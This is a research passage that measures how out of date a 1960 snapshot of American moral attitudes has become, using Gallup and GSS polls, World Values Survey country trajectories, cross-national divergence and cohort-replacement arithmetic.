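The criminal law covered most of the sexual matters in the basket. Every state had a sodomy law until Illinois repealed its own in 1961, and police used these laws mainly against gay men. The federal government had been dismissing gay and lesbian employees under a 1953 presidential order. Adultery was a crime in most states and the only ground for divorce in New York, and many states punished sex between unmarried people.

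In 1960, every state prohibited abortion, and most made an exception only to save the woman's life. Most states had the death penalty, and the United States executed 56 people that year.

### How far each answer moved

The table shows the poll reading nearest 1960 beside a recent one. The rate of change is the difference between the two readings divided by the number of years between them. For the question about a woman president, the years are counted from 1959.

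| Answer | Nearest 1960 | Recent level | Points a year | Majority flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of marriage between Black and white people | 4% (1958) | 94% (2021) | +1.4 | 1997 |
| Black and white pupils should go to the same schools (white adults) | about 50% (1956) | about 96% (1995) | +1.2 | about 1956 |
| Would vote for a qualified woman for president | about 55% (1958–63) | 94% (2019) | +0.7 | 1950s |
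| Approves of a married woman working if her husband can support her | about 48% (1960, estimated) | 88% (2025) | +0.6 | probably around 1960 |
| Sex before marriage is not wrong (1969); is morally acceptable (2026) | 21% (1969) | 65% (2026) | +0.8 | between 1973 and 1985 |
| Same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" | 11% (1973) | 62% (2021) | +1.1 | between 2010 and 2018 |
| Favours the death penalty for murder | 53% (1960) | 49% (2026) | −0.1 | 1966, reversed by 1967 |
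| Abortion is morally acceptable | no comparable reading | 49% (2026) | unknown | unknown |
| Married people having an affair is morally acceptable | 7% (2001) | 8% (2025) | 0.0 | none |

The samples differ in ways that matter for comparing the polls. Gallup's interviewers visited people at home in 1960 and telephone them now. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that the May 2026 poll, which supplies the figures for premarital sex and abortion, covered 1,001 adults with a margin of error of four points. YouGov's figure on married women's work comes from 1,119 adult citizens who had signed up to answer questions online.

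Approval of interracial marriage rose at a fairly even pace. It gained 16 points between 1958 and 1968, another 16 by 1978, 28 in the 19 years to 1997 and 30 in the 24 years to 2021, so the rise averaged between 1.2 and 1.6 points a year in each period. Approval did not visibly jump after the Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans in 1967, and a majority did not approve until thirty years later. The one large step was from 48% to 64% between two consecutive polls in the 1990s. Gallup's trend data don't show whether opinion moved that fast or whether one of the two samples was unusual.

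Support had less room to rise on the questions about schools, a woman president and married women's work. White support for shared schools had reached about 96% when NORC asked in 1995. YouGov's series on married women's work rose from 86% in 1993 to 88% in 2025, so a snapshot taken in the 1990s would still be almost exactly right on this question. The average rise of 0.6 points a year since 1960 combines a fast early rise with about thirty years of almost no change.

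The figure for a woman president may overstate acceptance. In April 2019, 94% of people told Gallup they would vote for a generally well-qualified candidate who happened to be a woman (Rutgers, *94% of Voters Say They Would Vote for a Woman President*, 2019). But in YouGov's October 2025 poll, fewer than half thought the country was ready for a woman president, down from two-thirds in 2015. That share fell 11 points between a poll just before the 2024 election, which Kamala Harris lost, and one taken days after it. People may be underestimating their neighbours, or some of the 94% may be giving the answer that sounds decent. Either way, a value snapshot should record what people would do themselves, because their guesses about the country can change within days of an election.

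### Same-sex relations and same-sex marriage

Attitudes to same-sex relations followed a different path from attitudes to interracial marriage. Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, reports that the share of General Social Survey respondents who called same-sex relations "not wrong at all" was 11% in 1973, 13% in 1990, 29% in 2000, 42% in 2010, 57% in 2018 and 62% in 2021. The share rose by about 0.1 percentage points a year until 1990, then by 1.6 a year in the 1990s, 1.3 in the 2000s and 1.9 from 2010 to 2018. The 2021 figure is less certain because NORC had moved most of the interviews online.

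Someone with only the first 17 years of data would have had good reason to think this attitude hardly changed. A straight line through those years gives about 17% for 2021, less than a third of the actual figure.

These numbers measure how the whole population, most of it heterosexual, judged gay and lesbian Americans. They give very little information about what gay and lesbian Americans thought of their own lives in 1960, and no pollster had a national sample of them. A snapshot built from such polls would have included a judgment of this minority that its members had almost no part in making.

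No pollster in 1960 asked whether same-sex couples should be able to marry, so the snapshot would have contained no answer. The AI would have had to infer one from its other views, and because every state treated sex between men as a crime, it would almost certainly have said no.

In 1996, when Gallup first asked whether same-sex marriages should be legally valid, 27% said yes. Support rose 44 points over the next 26 years, about 1.7 points a year. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), it was 71% in 2022 and 2023, fell to 69% in 2024, and then fell a little further each year, to 65% in May 2026.

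A six-point difference is only just large enough to take seriously. When two polls each have a margin of error of four points, the margin on the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. Chance is a less likely explanation because the readings fell steadily and because answers to a related question also fell. The share calling gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, then dropped sharply to 64% in 2023 and was 62% in 2026.

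Most of the decline came from Republicans. Their support for legal same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while support among independents fell six points to 67% and support among Democrats stayed at 87%. The Republican decline averaged 4.5 points a year, about three times the fastest rate in the table, although the exact figure is uncertain because Gallup interviews only a few hundred Republicans in each poll. After four years, a 2022 snapshot of Republican opinion would have a distance of about 0.18 on this question, against 0.06 for a snapshot of the whole country. Both would overstate acceptance, whereas a snapshot from 2001 would understate it.

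Acceptance of changing one's gender has also fallen. No pollster was asking about it in 1960 either. Gallup first asked in 2021, when 46% called it morally acceptable, and by 2026 the figure was 38%.

The 2026 poll also showed sudden drops on less political subjects. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of five of its 20 items fell by six to nine points in one year: birth control, having a baby outside marriage, gambling, sex between teenagers and cloning animals. These drops are weaker evidence of a general turn than they would be if Gallup had drawn a separate sample for each item. The same 1,001 people answered all 20 questions, so a sample that happened to lean conservative would push many of the answers down together. Another year or two of polls should settle whether opinion turned or the sample was unusual.

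### Attitudes that stayed put or swung back

Support for the death penalty has gone through three swings that total 80 points since 1960, though its net fall of four points makes it look like one of the most stable attitudes in the basket. It fell 11 points to 42% in 1966, the only time in Gallup's record that opponents outnumbered supporters, then rose 38 points to 80% in 1994 and fell 31 points to 49% in October 2026. During the rise, support grew by about 1.4 points a year, as fast as approval of interracial marriage.

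The distance between a 1960 snapshot and later polls on this question therefore rose and fell, from 0.11 in 1966 to 0.27 in 1994 and 0.04 in 2026. A developer who checked the system only in 2026 would have found it nearly up to date and missed the decades when it was badly out of date.

Leaving out people with no opinion nearly doubles the gap in support between 1960 and 2026, from 0.04 to about 0.07. Among those who took a side, support fell from 60% (53 ÷ 89) to 52% (49 ÷ 94). Among all respondents, opposition rose from 36% to 45%.

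Support for the death penalty fell below half in Gallup's October 2026 poll for the first time since 1971, according to Angelus News' *Support for death penalty dips to minority among US adults*. Gallup began interviewing the day after Tennessee tried and failed to execute a woman, Christa Pike, and some of the drop may be a reaction to the failed execution. But the share calling the death penalty morally acceptable had already reached a record low of 52% in Gallup's May poll, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Public Opinion*.

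The Pew Research Center, which mostly surveys people online, finds higher support for the death penalty than Gallup does. Oliphant and Cerda (2026), in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, report 66% support among 3,554 adults in July 2026. Gallup's telephone poll three months later found support 17 points lower. The interview method explains much of the gap. Pew ran telephone and online surveys at almost the same time on three occasions in 2019 and 2020, and support was 9 to 13 points lower by telephone each time. People may be more willing to endorse executions online than to an interviewer.

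Telephone polls are more comparable to 1960 because an interviewer asked the question then too. But the change since 1960 is less than half the smallest gap between Pew's telephone and online results, so the polls can't show whether Americans' support for the death penalty has fallen. The polls also differ on the recent trend, with Pew's online figure rising from 60% in April 2021 to 66% in 2026.

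Disapproval of affairs has been stable. The share of Americans calling them morally acceptable was 7% in 2001 and 8% in 2025, according to Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*, and in May 2026, 89% called them morally wrong. FOX 13 Seattle's *When it comes to morality, there's one thing almost all Americans think* (2026) reports that Pew, which offered "not a moral issue" as a third answer, still found 90% calling affairs wrong. Acceptance of premarital sex tripled over roughly the same decades, so the stability doesn't come from a general reluctance to change views about sex.

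Around 1960, more than nine in ten Americans seem to have disapproved of extramarital affairs, and a similarly large majority of interracial marriage. Disapproval of affairs has lasted, while attitudes toward interracial marriage have reversed almost completely. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the 1960 percentages, so near-unanimity is weak evidence that an attitude will last.

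In May 2026, 49% of Americans called abortion morally acceptable and 41% called it morally wrong. The poll questions differ too much to compare that 49% with the similar share who backed Sherri Finkbine in 1962. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni notes in Experimental History's *You're probably wrong about how things have changed* that Americans were already split on abortion in the 1970s and that decades of campaigning barely changed their views. The share calling it acceptable did reach a high of 54% in 2024, two years after the Supreme Court removed the constitutional right to abortion, before returning to 49%.

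### Scoring the whole basket

Most of these questions have two sides, so each distance is just the change in points divided by 100. For the General Social Survey's four-answer question on same-sex relations, the score uses only the share answering "not wrong at all". Leaving abortion aside for now, the other eight distances, in the order of the table, give

$$S = \frac{0.90+0.46+0.39+0.40+0.44+0.51+0.04+0.01}{8} = \frac{3.15}{8} \approx 0.39$$

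In the *ChronoCulture* data, which span at most about thirty years per question, only 4% of pairs had a distance of 0.20 or more, compared with six of the eight questions here. The longer interval explains part of the difference, and the choice of questions probably explains much of the rest.

The averages by subject are 0.68 for race, 0.40 for women's roles, 0.32 for sex and 0.04 for punishment. Weighting these four subjects equally, instead of the eight questions, gives a staleness of 0.36. An error of ten points in the estimate for married women's work would change the total by only about 0.01.

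Abortion adds some uncertainty, but because 49% accept it today, its distance from 1960 is at most 0.51, whatever people thought then. Same-sex marriage adds a distance of 0.65 if the system would have treated support as zero. With both questions included, the basket has ten items and a staleness between 0.38 (3.80 ÷ 10) and 0.43 (4.31 ÷ 10). If attitudes to abortion have not changed at all, adding that question alone lowers the score from 0.39 to 0.35 (3.15 ÷ 9), and adding same-sex marriage then raises it to 0.38.

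Leaving out today's culture-war issues makes the 1960 snapshot slightly more stale. If a question counts as contested when neither side now has 70% of the public, this removes premarital sex, same-sex relations and the death penalty. The distances on the remaining five questions add up to 2.16, and the staleness rises from 0.39 to 0.43. The snapshot is furthest from current opinion on questions that Americans have since stopped arguing about, such as interracial marriage. Removing the questions that were contested in 1960, by the same 70% test, gives a similar result. Schools, a woman president, married women's work and the death penalty drop out, and the staleness of the rest is 1.86 ÷ 4, or 0.47.

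One question does have a large effect. Without interracial marriage, the staleness of the other seven is 2.25 ÷ 7, or 0.32.

A snapshot that stored only the majority's answer would have aged much better. The latest polls show it would now be wrong on interracial marriage, premarital sex and same-sex relations, and perhaps on married women's work, where the majority in 1960 is uncertain. On schools and a woman president, most Americans in 1960 already gave the answer they give now. Apart from the brief reversal on the death penalty in 1966 and the doubt about married women's work, the first clear error would have come between 1973 and 1985, when the share calling premarital sex wrong fell below half. A system that acted on majorities alone might have gone 13 to 25 years without an obvious failure, while the minorities who disagreed with it kept growing.

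### Two wider lists

Gallup drew up its list of moral issues in 2001 without knowing how opinion would move, so it is a useful check on a basket chosen with hindsight. The review of 2001 to 2025 gives the starting and latest levels for nine of the issues, though a few appear only as phrases such as "almost two-thirds". The changes were roughly 24 points for same-sex relations, 17 for medical testing on animals, 14 for polygamy, 11 for stem cell research, 7 each for suicide and the death penalty, 1 each for affairs and human cloning, and none for gambling. The average change over the 24 years was about 9 points, or a staleness of 0.09.

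That is about 0.4 points a year. The eight scored questions in the 1960 basket moved nearly twice as fast, by an average of 0.7 points a year. The nine issues are an imperfect sample of Gallup's list, because the review gives no starting level for divorce, premarital sex or having a baby outside marriage, all of which became considerably more accepted. It also describes attitudes to fur and animal cloning as largely unchanged. Even so, a snapshot from 2001 seems to have gone out of date more slowly than the 1960 basket suggests. Hindsight in choosing the 1960 questions may explain much of the difference, though moral attitudes may also have changed more slowly overall since 2001.

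A longer list comes from Mastroianni and Dana (2022), in *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change*. They asked 150 people to name topics on which American opinion had changed over the past fifty years, then found 51 questions that national polls had asked in the same or very similar form at least ten years apart. This method should favour attitudes that moved, because people named changes they thought they had noticed. But on several questions, opinion hardly moved or went the other way from what people expected. Support fell from 58% to 48% for an assault weapons ban, from 42% to 35% for limiting immigration, and from 64% to 57% for the death penalty. People thought support for the death penalty had dropped from 67% to 50%.

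Mastroianni and Dana asked a representative sample of 943 Americans to estimate the earliest and latest poll results. The average guess overstated the change on 57% of the questions, understated it on 20%, and got its direction wrong on another 20%. More than half the time, people were wrong about whether an opinion had gone from a minority view to a majority one or the reverse. A second study found that people imagine the past as more conservative than it was, which is a likely cause of these errors.

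A developer who reconstructed the values of 1960 from general knowledge would probably make the same mistake. The snapshot would show a country firmly against a woman president and mixed schools, when about half or more of the people polled already accepted both. Because this imagined 1960 would be further from the present than the real one, the developer would overestimate how out of date the values of 1960 are.

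Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025) conclude in *The accuracy of gist* that the public has a sound sense of which attitudes moved and roughly how much, even if it gets the percentages wrong. They reanalysed these data along with two other studies and found a correlation of about 0.7 between perceived change and change in the polls. Of the people who thought an attitude had moved at all, 70% had the direction right.

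Both findings can be true, because a correlation doesn't depend on scale. If people doubled the size of every change, the correlation would be unaffected, but they would still overestimate how far opinion had moved. So a developer could reasonably use public impressions to decide which parts of a snapshot to check first, but would need polls to measure how out of date those parts are. The fastest changes need particular care, because both teams found that people underestimate them. Mastroianni and Dana's clearest cases were three questions about interracial marriage. In 1990, between 40% and 50% of Americans said they would oppose a close relative marrying someone who was Black, Hispanic or Asian. Those figures have since fallen below 10%.

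## Rates of change across countries in the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey has repeated the same questions in enough countries to compare how fast their attitudes change. Some countries change several times faster than others, and in a few the trend has reversed, so a developer can't use a single rate to predict when a value snapshot will go out of date everywhere. Approval of interracial marriage in the United States rose by about 1.4 points a year, but that figure is of little use for a system that also serves people in Colombia or India.

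### The Inglehart–Welzel map

Comparing countries on hundreds of questions is unwieldy, so researchers often reduce each country's answers to two scores. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel plotted these scores on a chart now known as the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. One axis runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, obedience to authority and traditional family norms, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, gender equality, political participation and quality of life.

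Ten questions determine a country's position on the map, five for each axis. For the traditional axis, interviewers ask how important God is in people's lives, whether abortion is justifiable, how proud people are of their nationality, and whether more respect for authority would be a good thing. They also ask people to pick up to five qualities that children should learn at home. The map uses four of those qualities, and counts independence and determination as secular, and religious faith and obedience as traditional. If these four are counted separately, this axis has eight components. The survival axis uses questions about happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions, whether homosexuality is justifiable, and which national goals matter most.

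The components have different answer scales, so they need a common unit before anyone can average them. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, subtract the average answer of all the survey's respondents from the country's average and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. They reverse the sign where a high answer indicates traditional or survival values, and then take the plain average of the components. In symbols, a country's score on an axis with $n$ components is

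$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\frac{\bar{x}_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the country's average on component $i$, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the average and standard deviation across all respondents, and $s_i$ is 1 or −1.

Respondents answer the question about homosexuality on a scale from 1 to 10, and their average is 3.58 with a standard deviation of 3.21. If a country's average rose from 3.58 to 5.00, its score on this question would rise by 1.42 ÷ 3.21, or 0.44. Because the question is one of five components, the country would move 0.44 ÷ 5, or about 0.09, towards self-expression. That is a modest but visible move, since the average country is 0.40 from the centre of the map.

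A fairly large change on one moral question therefore makes a small difference on the map. The map includes happiness and trust, which aren't moral attitudes, and leaves out attitudes to divorce and suicide. It also uses national averages, so a country could split into two hostile camps without moving. The map is a reasonable guide to how fast a country's general outlook is changing, but distances on it don't measure staleness and can't be compared with the staleness figures from the 1960 basket.

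### How 40 countries moved

Daryani and colleagues built their survey record to test language models. The models' picture of a country was on average 4.5 to 7 years behind its latest survey, depending on the model. The record covers the 40 countries that took part in at least three of the four waves between about 1999 and 2023, including the most recent. A country's rate of change is the total length of the path joining its positions in order, divided by the number of decades.

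Colombia had the shortest path per decade, at 0.072, followed by the Philippines at 0.086, Cyprus at 0.113 and Russia at 0.119. Zimbabwe's path was 0.49 over the 19 years from 2001 to 2020, or about 0.26 per decade, more than three and a half times Colombia's rate.

The researchers classed a country as stable if its path was shorter than 0.13 per decade, about a third of the average country's distance from the centre. Four countries met this cutoff, which is somewhat arbitrary. At 0.10, only Colombia and the Philippines would count as stable, and at 0.16 at least eight more countries would join the four, including the Netherlands, Brazil and Japan. Sampling error tends to lengthen measured paths, just as it inflates small staleness figures, so some of the slowest countries may have barely moved.

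For the other 36 countries, the researchers measured the straightness of each country's path by dividing the straight-line distance between its first and last positions by the length of the path. Straightness is 1 for a path that never bends and 0 for one that ends where it began. To allow for sampling error, they redrew respondents at random from each survey 2,000 times and recalculated straightness each time. They classed a path as directional if the resulting range was entirely above 0.7, as a candidate reversal if it was entirely below 0.5, and as ambiguous otherwise.

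Seven countries passed the first test for a reversal, which was low straightness. A right-angled turn can also make straightness low, so the researchers checked that each path had doubled back. All seven had, turning by 129 to 169 degrees, where 180 is a complete reversal of direction. The researchers then redrew the paths using two indices that Welzel had built separately to measure similar values. Vietnam's path was almost perfectly straight on those indices, at 0.97, so they moved it to the ambiguous group, leaving six reversals.

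| Type of path | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 4 | Colombia, Cyprus, Philippines, Russia |
| Directional | 10 | Brazil, Canada, Germany, Kyrgyzstan, Netherlands, Romania, Serbia, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey |
| Reversing | 6 | India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea, Zimbabwe |
| Ambiguous | 20 | Argentina, Australia, Chile, China, Egypt, Hong Kong, Iran, Iraq, Malaysia, Mexico, Morocco, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, Singapore, Ukraine, United States, Uruguay, Vietnam |

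Japan and South Korea are weaker cases than the other four. Japan only just met the first test, and South Korea would have failed it on Welzel's indices, where its straightness was too high, at 0.70. But some of the 20 ambiguous countries may also have reversed. Most of the 40 took part only three times in this period, which leaves a single point at which a bend could show.

A developer who wants to extrapolate from past change needs a country whose attitudes have followed a fairly straight path, and only ten of the 40 countries clearly qualify. The United States is not one of them, despite its steep trends on particular questions.

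Speed alone is also a poor guide to how out of date a snapshot is when a country's attitudes reverse direction. Zimbabwe travelled 0.49 between 2001 and 2020, but its straightness was below 0.5, so it ended less than 0.25 from where it started. A snapshot from 2001 would have been more out of date in 2012 than the 2020 survey suggests, much as the 1960 snapshot was on the death penalty in 1994.

### Countries moving apart

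Despite the reversals, nearly all 40 countries ended up closer to the secular and self-expression ends of the map than they started. Countries moving in the same direction at different speeds can still drift apart, and Daryani and colleagues note that the surveys of the past four decades show divergence. Many twentieth-century social scientists had expected economic growth, trade and mass media to bring national values together.

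The World Values Survey asked 40 questions about values in all seven of its waves, and 76 countries took part in at least two. Between 1981 and 2022, national averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40. The standard deviation of these averages grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. On questions like these, people in Europe, the Americas and Oceania became more accepting of individual choice and put less weight on obedience, while average answers in Asia and Africa changed little. But neighbouring countries became more alike.

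Part of the divergence between countries could come from the survey itself, because later waves included many more countries. But 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s were also further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, with no clear change after that. The divergence seems real, but it has probably slowed.

Canada and Hong Kong both had a national income of roughly $25,000 per person in 2000 and roughly $50,000 by 2020. With answers rescaled from 0 to 1, the average rating of homosexuality as justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened from 0.20 to 0.30. A value target frozen at the earlier ratings would understate the later ones by 0.25 in Canada and 0.15 in Hong Kong.

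Suppose a developer had built a system on Canadian answers in 2000 and also sold it in Hong Kong. By 2020, the old Canadian average of 0.49 would have been 0.25 away from opinion in Canada but 0.05 away in Hong Kong. Updating the system with new Canadian answers would have closed the gap in Canada but widened the one in Hong Kong to 0.30. Revising a target on one country's schedule, with that country's answers, can therefore make it less accurate in other countries.

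### Homosexuality, abortion and divorce

Since its first wave, the survey has asked whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable. Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel (2015), in *Emancipating Sexuality*, combined the three into an index from 0 to 1 and compared each society's earliest survey with its latest, at least ten years later. Across 50 societies, the index rose by an average of 0.10 over an average of 17 years, or 0.006 a year. It rose by more than 0.05 in 37 societies, fell by more than 0.05 in five, and changed by 0.05 or less in the other eight.

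Eleven rich societies, among them Japan, Sweden and the United States, took part in both 1981 and 2008. Their average rise was 0.20 over 27 years, or 0.007 a year. If they are all among the 50, the other 39 rose by an average of (50 × 0.10 − 11 × 0.20) ÷ 39, or about 0.07, over an average of about 14 years, or 0.005 a year. The gap in yearly rates is smaller than the gap in totals because the rich countries had been in the survey longer.

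Countries started from very different levels. In the latest surveys then available, the index was 0.03 in Bangladesh and 0.05 in Zimbabwe, compared with 0.69 in Norway and 0.80 in Sweden. Even if acceptance in Bangladesh had risen at the rich countries' rate of 0.007 a year, it would have taken about a century to reach Sweden's level.

Alexander and colleagues found that acceptance rose most where people had become less religious, with Spain and China at opposite ends of that pattern. In Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, religion recovered after Soviet rule ended, and the researchers think this kept acceptance from rising. Inglehart explains fast and slow change more broadly, by how secure people felt while growing up.

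National figures for one of the three questions show the contrast more plainly. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) merges the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and counts everyone who answers from 1 to 4 on the ten-point scale. Two charts on the same website, *Homophobic attitudes have fallen in Western Europe and the United States* and *Hostility toward homosexuality remains common in many of the world's largest countries*, give these shares:

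| Country | Earlier wave | Wave of 2017–22 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 70% (1981–84) | 19% | −51 |
| United States | 75% (1981–84) | 28% | −47 |
| Great Britain | 61% (1981–84) | 15% | −46 |
| Sweden | 48% (1981–84) | 9% | −39 |
| Netherlands | 34% (1981–84) | 6% | −28 |
| Pakistan | 100% (1999–2004) | 91% | −9 |
| Indonesia | 98% (1999–2004) | 93% | −5 |
| China | 87% (1999–2004) | 83% | −4 |
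| Russia | 71% (1999–2004) | 75% | +4 |
| India | 52% (1999–2004) | 65% | +13 |

The first five rows cover about twice as many years as the last five, so the totals exaggerate the difference in speed. The yearly gap is still large. Spain's share fell by about 1.3 points a year (51 ÷ 38) and China's by about 0.2 (4 ÷ 18).

The smallest changes are also uncertain. China's four-point fall may be mostly noise. Its samples in the two waves had 1,000 and 3,036 people, which gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points on the difference, and probably more because interviewers visit clusters of neighbouring households.

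A snapshot that stored only the majority's answer would have gone out of date in Spain, the United States and Great Britain, where the majority against homosexuality became a minority. In the other seven countries, the majority was on the same side at the end of the period as at the start. In the Netherlands and Sweden, condemning homosexuality was already a minority view by the first wave.

### The age of one snapshot in three countries

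Great Britain, India and Pakistan are useful to compare because the years of their interviews are known. The British data are from 1981 and 2022, according to The Conversation's *The UK now ranks as one of the most socially liberal countries*. Daryani and colleagues date the interviews in India to 2001 and 2023 and those in Pakistan to 2001 and 2018. India and Pakistan also took part in the survey in the 1990s, but the chart starts with their 2001 interviews.

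Counting answers from 1 to 4 as one side of a two-sided question gives these distances:

| | Great Britain | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the readings | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Years between them | 41 | 22 | 17 |
| Distance per year | 0.0112 | 0.0059 | 0.0053 |
| Distance after 20 years at that rate | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| British snapshot of equal staleness | 20 years | 10.5 years | 9.4 years |

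The last row shows how long Britain would take to change as much as each country does in 20 years. A 20-year-old Indian snapshot would be about as out of date as a British one that is 10.5 years old (0.0059 × 20 ÷ 0.0112). At least on this question, a snapshot goes out of date about half as fast in India and Pakistan as in Britain.

The rate of change within a country also varies over time. The share of British people who called homosexuality justifiable rose from 12% in 1981 to 33% in 2009 and 66% in 2022, or 0.75 points a year until 2009 and 2.5 points a year afterwards. A 20-year-old snapshot of Indian attitudes would be as out of date as a British one about 16 years old at Britain's slower rate, or about five years old at its faster rate.

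These British figures also rise by 54 points in total, while the share answering from 1 to 4 falls by 46 points. The two measures divide the ten-point scale in different places, and neither is a full Wasserstein distance.

Indian opinion moved in the opposite direction from British opinion, which the distances don't show. The share of Indians who called homosexuality never or rarely justifiable rose from 52% in 2001 to 65% in 2023. If a developer had tried to keep the 2001 Indian snapshot current by applying the British rate of change, the estimate for 2023 would have been about 27% (52 − 1.12 × 22). That is 38 points too low, an error almost three times as large as that of the unadjusted snapshot.

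The Indian figures also need some caution. India is one of the six countries whose paths on the Inglehart–Welzel map reversed, in its case around 2012, so comparing two readings 22 years apart may miss a rise and a fall. A change in translation could also have affected the answers, as it did elsewhere for the question about army rule.

### Gender attitudes after the mid-1990s

Rates also differ by topic. Alexander and colleagues report that in the eleven rich societies that took part from 1981 to 2008, support for gender equality rose by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, half the rise in acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce.

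Many researchers have concluded that the movement towards equality between men and women stalled. Knight and Brinton (2017), in *One Egalitarianism or Several?*, describe two decades of steady change in attitudes, women's employment and politics, followed by a slowdown in all three by the mid-1990s. The American series on married women's paid work has been almost flat since 1993, which fits this account, though the series had little room left to rise.

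Knight and Brinton's results are a reason to doubt that the stall would have kept a 1995 snapshot current for longer. They argue that researchers had placed everyone on a single scale from traditional to egalitarian and treated anyone in the middle as still moving toward egalitarian views. But a person can reject the idea that men should come first and still believe that men and women are naturally suited to different things. Another person may think that the sexes are alike but that couples should be free to divide work and childcare however they like.

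To allow for people who combine different views, Knight and Brinton used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups by the pattern of their answers. In 17 European countries, they found one traditional group and three egalitarian ones. The group they call liberal egalitarian comes closest to the usual meaning of "egalitarian". The other two, egalitarian familism and flexible egalitarianism, combine support for equality with different views about natural differences and free choice. Together, these two made up about half the sample.

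The traditional group shrank in all 17 countries over two decades, but liberal egalitarianism did not simply replace the traditional view in any of them. The people who left the group, or the younger people who never joined it, did not all adopt the same view, and the countries remained divided over which kind of equality they favoured.

Average scores on a single scale of gender attitudes could hold steady for years while people moved between the three egalitarian groups, and a staleness figure based on that scale would miss the change. A system built on the averages might also treat everyone who supports equal careers as wanting mothers of young children back at work, which would misrepresent a large share of Europeans. A snapshot can avoid both problems by recording how answers to different questions go together as well as the share of people giving each one, as Libovický's findings also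 suggested.

### What the latest wave leaves out

The seventh wave is the newest the survey has released. Americans and Russians answered it in 2017, so a target built from it in 2026 would rest on nine-year-old answers in those two countries. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports a £1 million grant to carry out the next wave in the United Kingdom in 2026. Until teams in other countries release their results from that wave, the survey can't show whether acceptance has also fallen abroad, as it recently has in the United States.

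The survey covers adults living in private homes, whatever their citizenship, so it leaves out people under 18, prisoners, soldiers in barracks, people in care homes and homeless people. National samples may also include too few indigenous people. Apart from children, these groups are small in most countries, but an AI system may make decisions about them, and their views could be changing at a different rate from the rest of the population's.

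The rates also leave out many countries. The survey has covered about 120 countries since 1981, but the path data include only 40. Only two of those, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, are in sub-Saharan Africa, which has more than a billion people.

Even countries surveyed regularly have gaps in their data. Nine of the 40 countries lacked usable answers to at least one component of the map. In Egypt, Iraq, Morocco, Peru and Turkey, the question on homosexuality did not meet the researchers' requirement that more than half the sample answer it in every wave used. According to Daryani and colleagues, the gaps are concentrated in politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. They kept these countries and scored them on fewer questions, because dropping them would have skewed the sample towards places where such subjects are easier to discuss.

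## How generational turnover and changed minds set the pace

Repeated surveys show how fast attitudes changed in Britain or India, but a developer who wants to project a trend forward also needs to know what produced it. Average opinion can shift through cohort replacement, in which older generations die and younger ones reach adulthood with different views, or through within-person change, in which living people alter their views. (A cohort is a group of people born in the same year or span of years.) Cohort replacement is slow and gives some warning, since pollsters can ask 18-year-olds what they think now. Within-person change can happen within a few years, and it can reverse.

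### How fast turnover can move opinion

If people live for about 60 years after turning 18, a stable population replaces about 1.7% of its adults each year (1 ÷ 60). If the new adults are 30 points more accepting of some practice than the people who die, average acceptance rises by about 0.5 points a year (0.017 × 30), even if nobody changes their mind.

American support for same-sex marriage rose by about 1.7 points a year between 1996 and 2022, nearly three times as fast as turnover would raise it if new adults were 30 points more accepting than the people they replaced. For turnover alone to produce that rise, the gap would have to be 85 points (1.7 ÷ 0.02), with support at something like 5% among those dying and 90% among 18-year-olds. That would have to be true even in 1996, when support was 27% in the country as a whole. With a 30-point gap, turnover explains about 16 of the 44 points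 gained (0.6 × 26), and changed minds account for the other 28. The 30-point gap is an assumption, but a 50-point gap would still leave 18 points that turnover can't explain.

At this rate of replacement, turnover can move opinion by at most two points a year, even if every newcomer disagrees with the person they replace. Republican support for same-sex marriage fell by 4.5 points a year after 2022, so some Republicans must have changed their minds or some supporters of same-sex marriage must have stopped calling themselves Republicans.

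The six-point national decline over those four years may also understate how many people changed their minds. If turnover was still adding 0.6 points a year, support among living Americans must have dropped by about eight points for the net fall to be six. That assumes 18-year-olds are still much more accepting than the people who are dying, which may no longer be true.

### Firebaugh's decomposition

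Surveys rarely record what people thought shortly before they died, so analysts have to estimate the contribution of turnover from the surveys as a whole. In 1989 the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published a simple method for this, linear decomposition. Fosse's *Dissecting the Lexis Table* names him among the many researchers who built on a 1965 essay by Norman Ryder, which proposed comparing how the lives of successive cohorts unfold.

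The analyst pools the respondents from every survey and fits one equation to their answers:

$$y = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{survey year} + b_2 \times \text{birth year}$$

Here $y$ is 100 if a respondent accepts the practice and 0 if not. The slope $b_1$ is the yearly rise in acceptance among people with the same birth year. The slope $b_2$ is the difference in acceptance, within any one survey, between people whose birth years are a year apart. If the surveys took place in years $T_1$ and $T_2$, and the average birth year of adults was $C_1$ at the first and $C_2$ at the second, then

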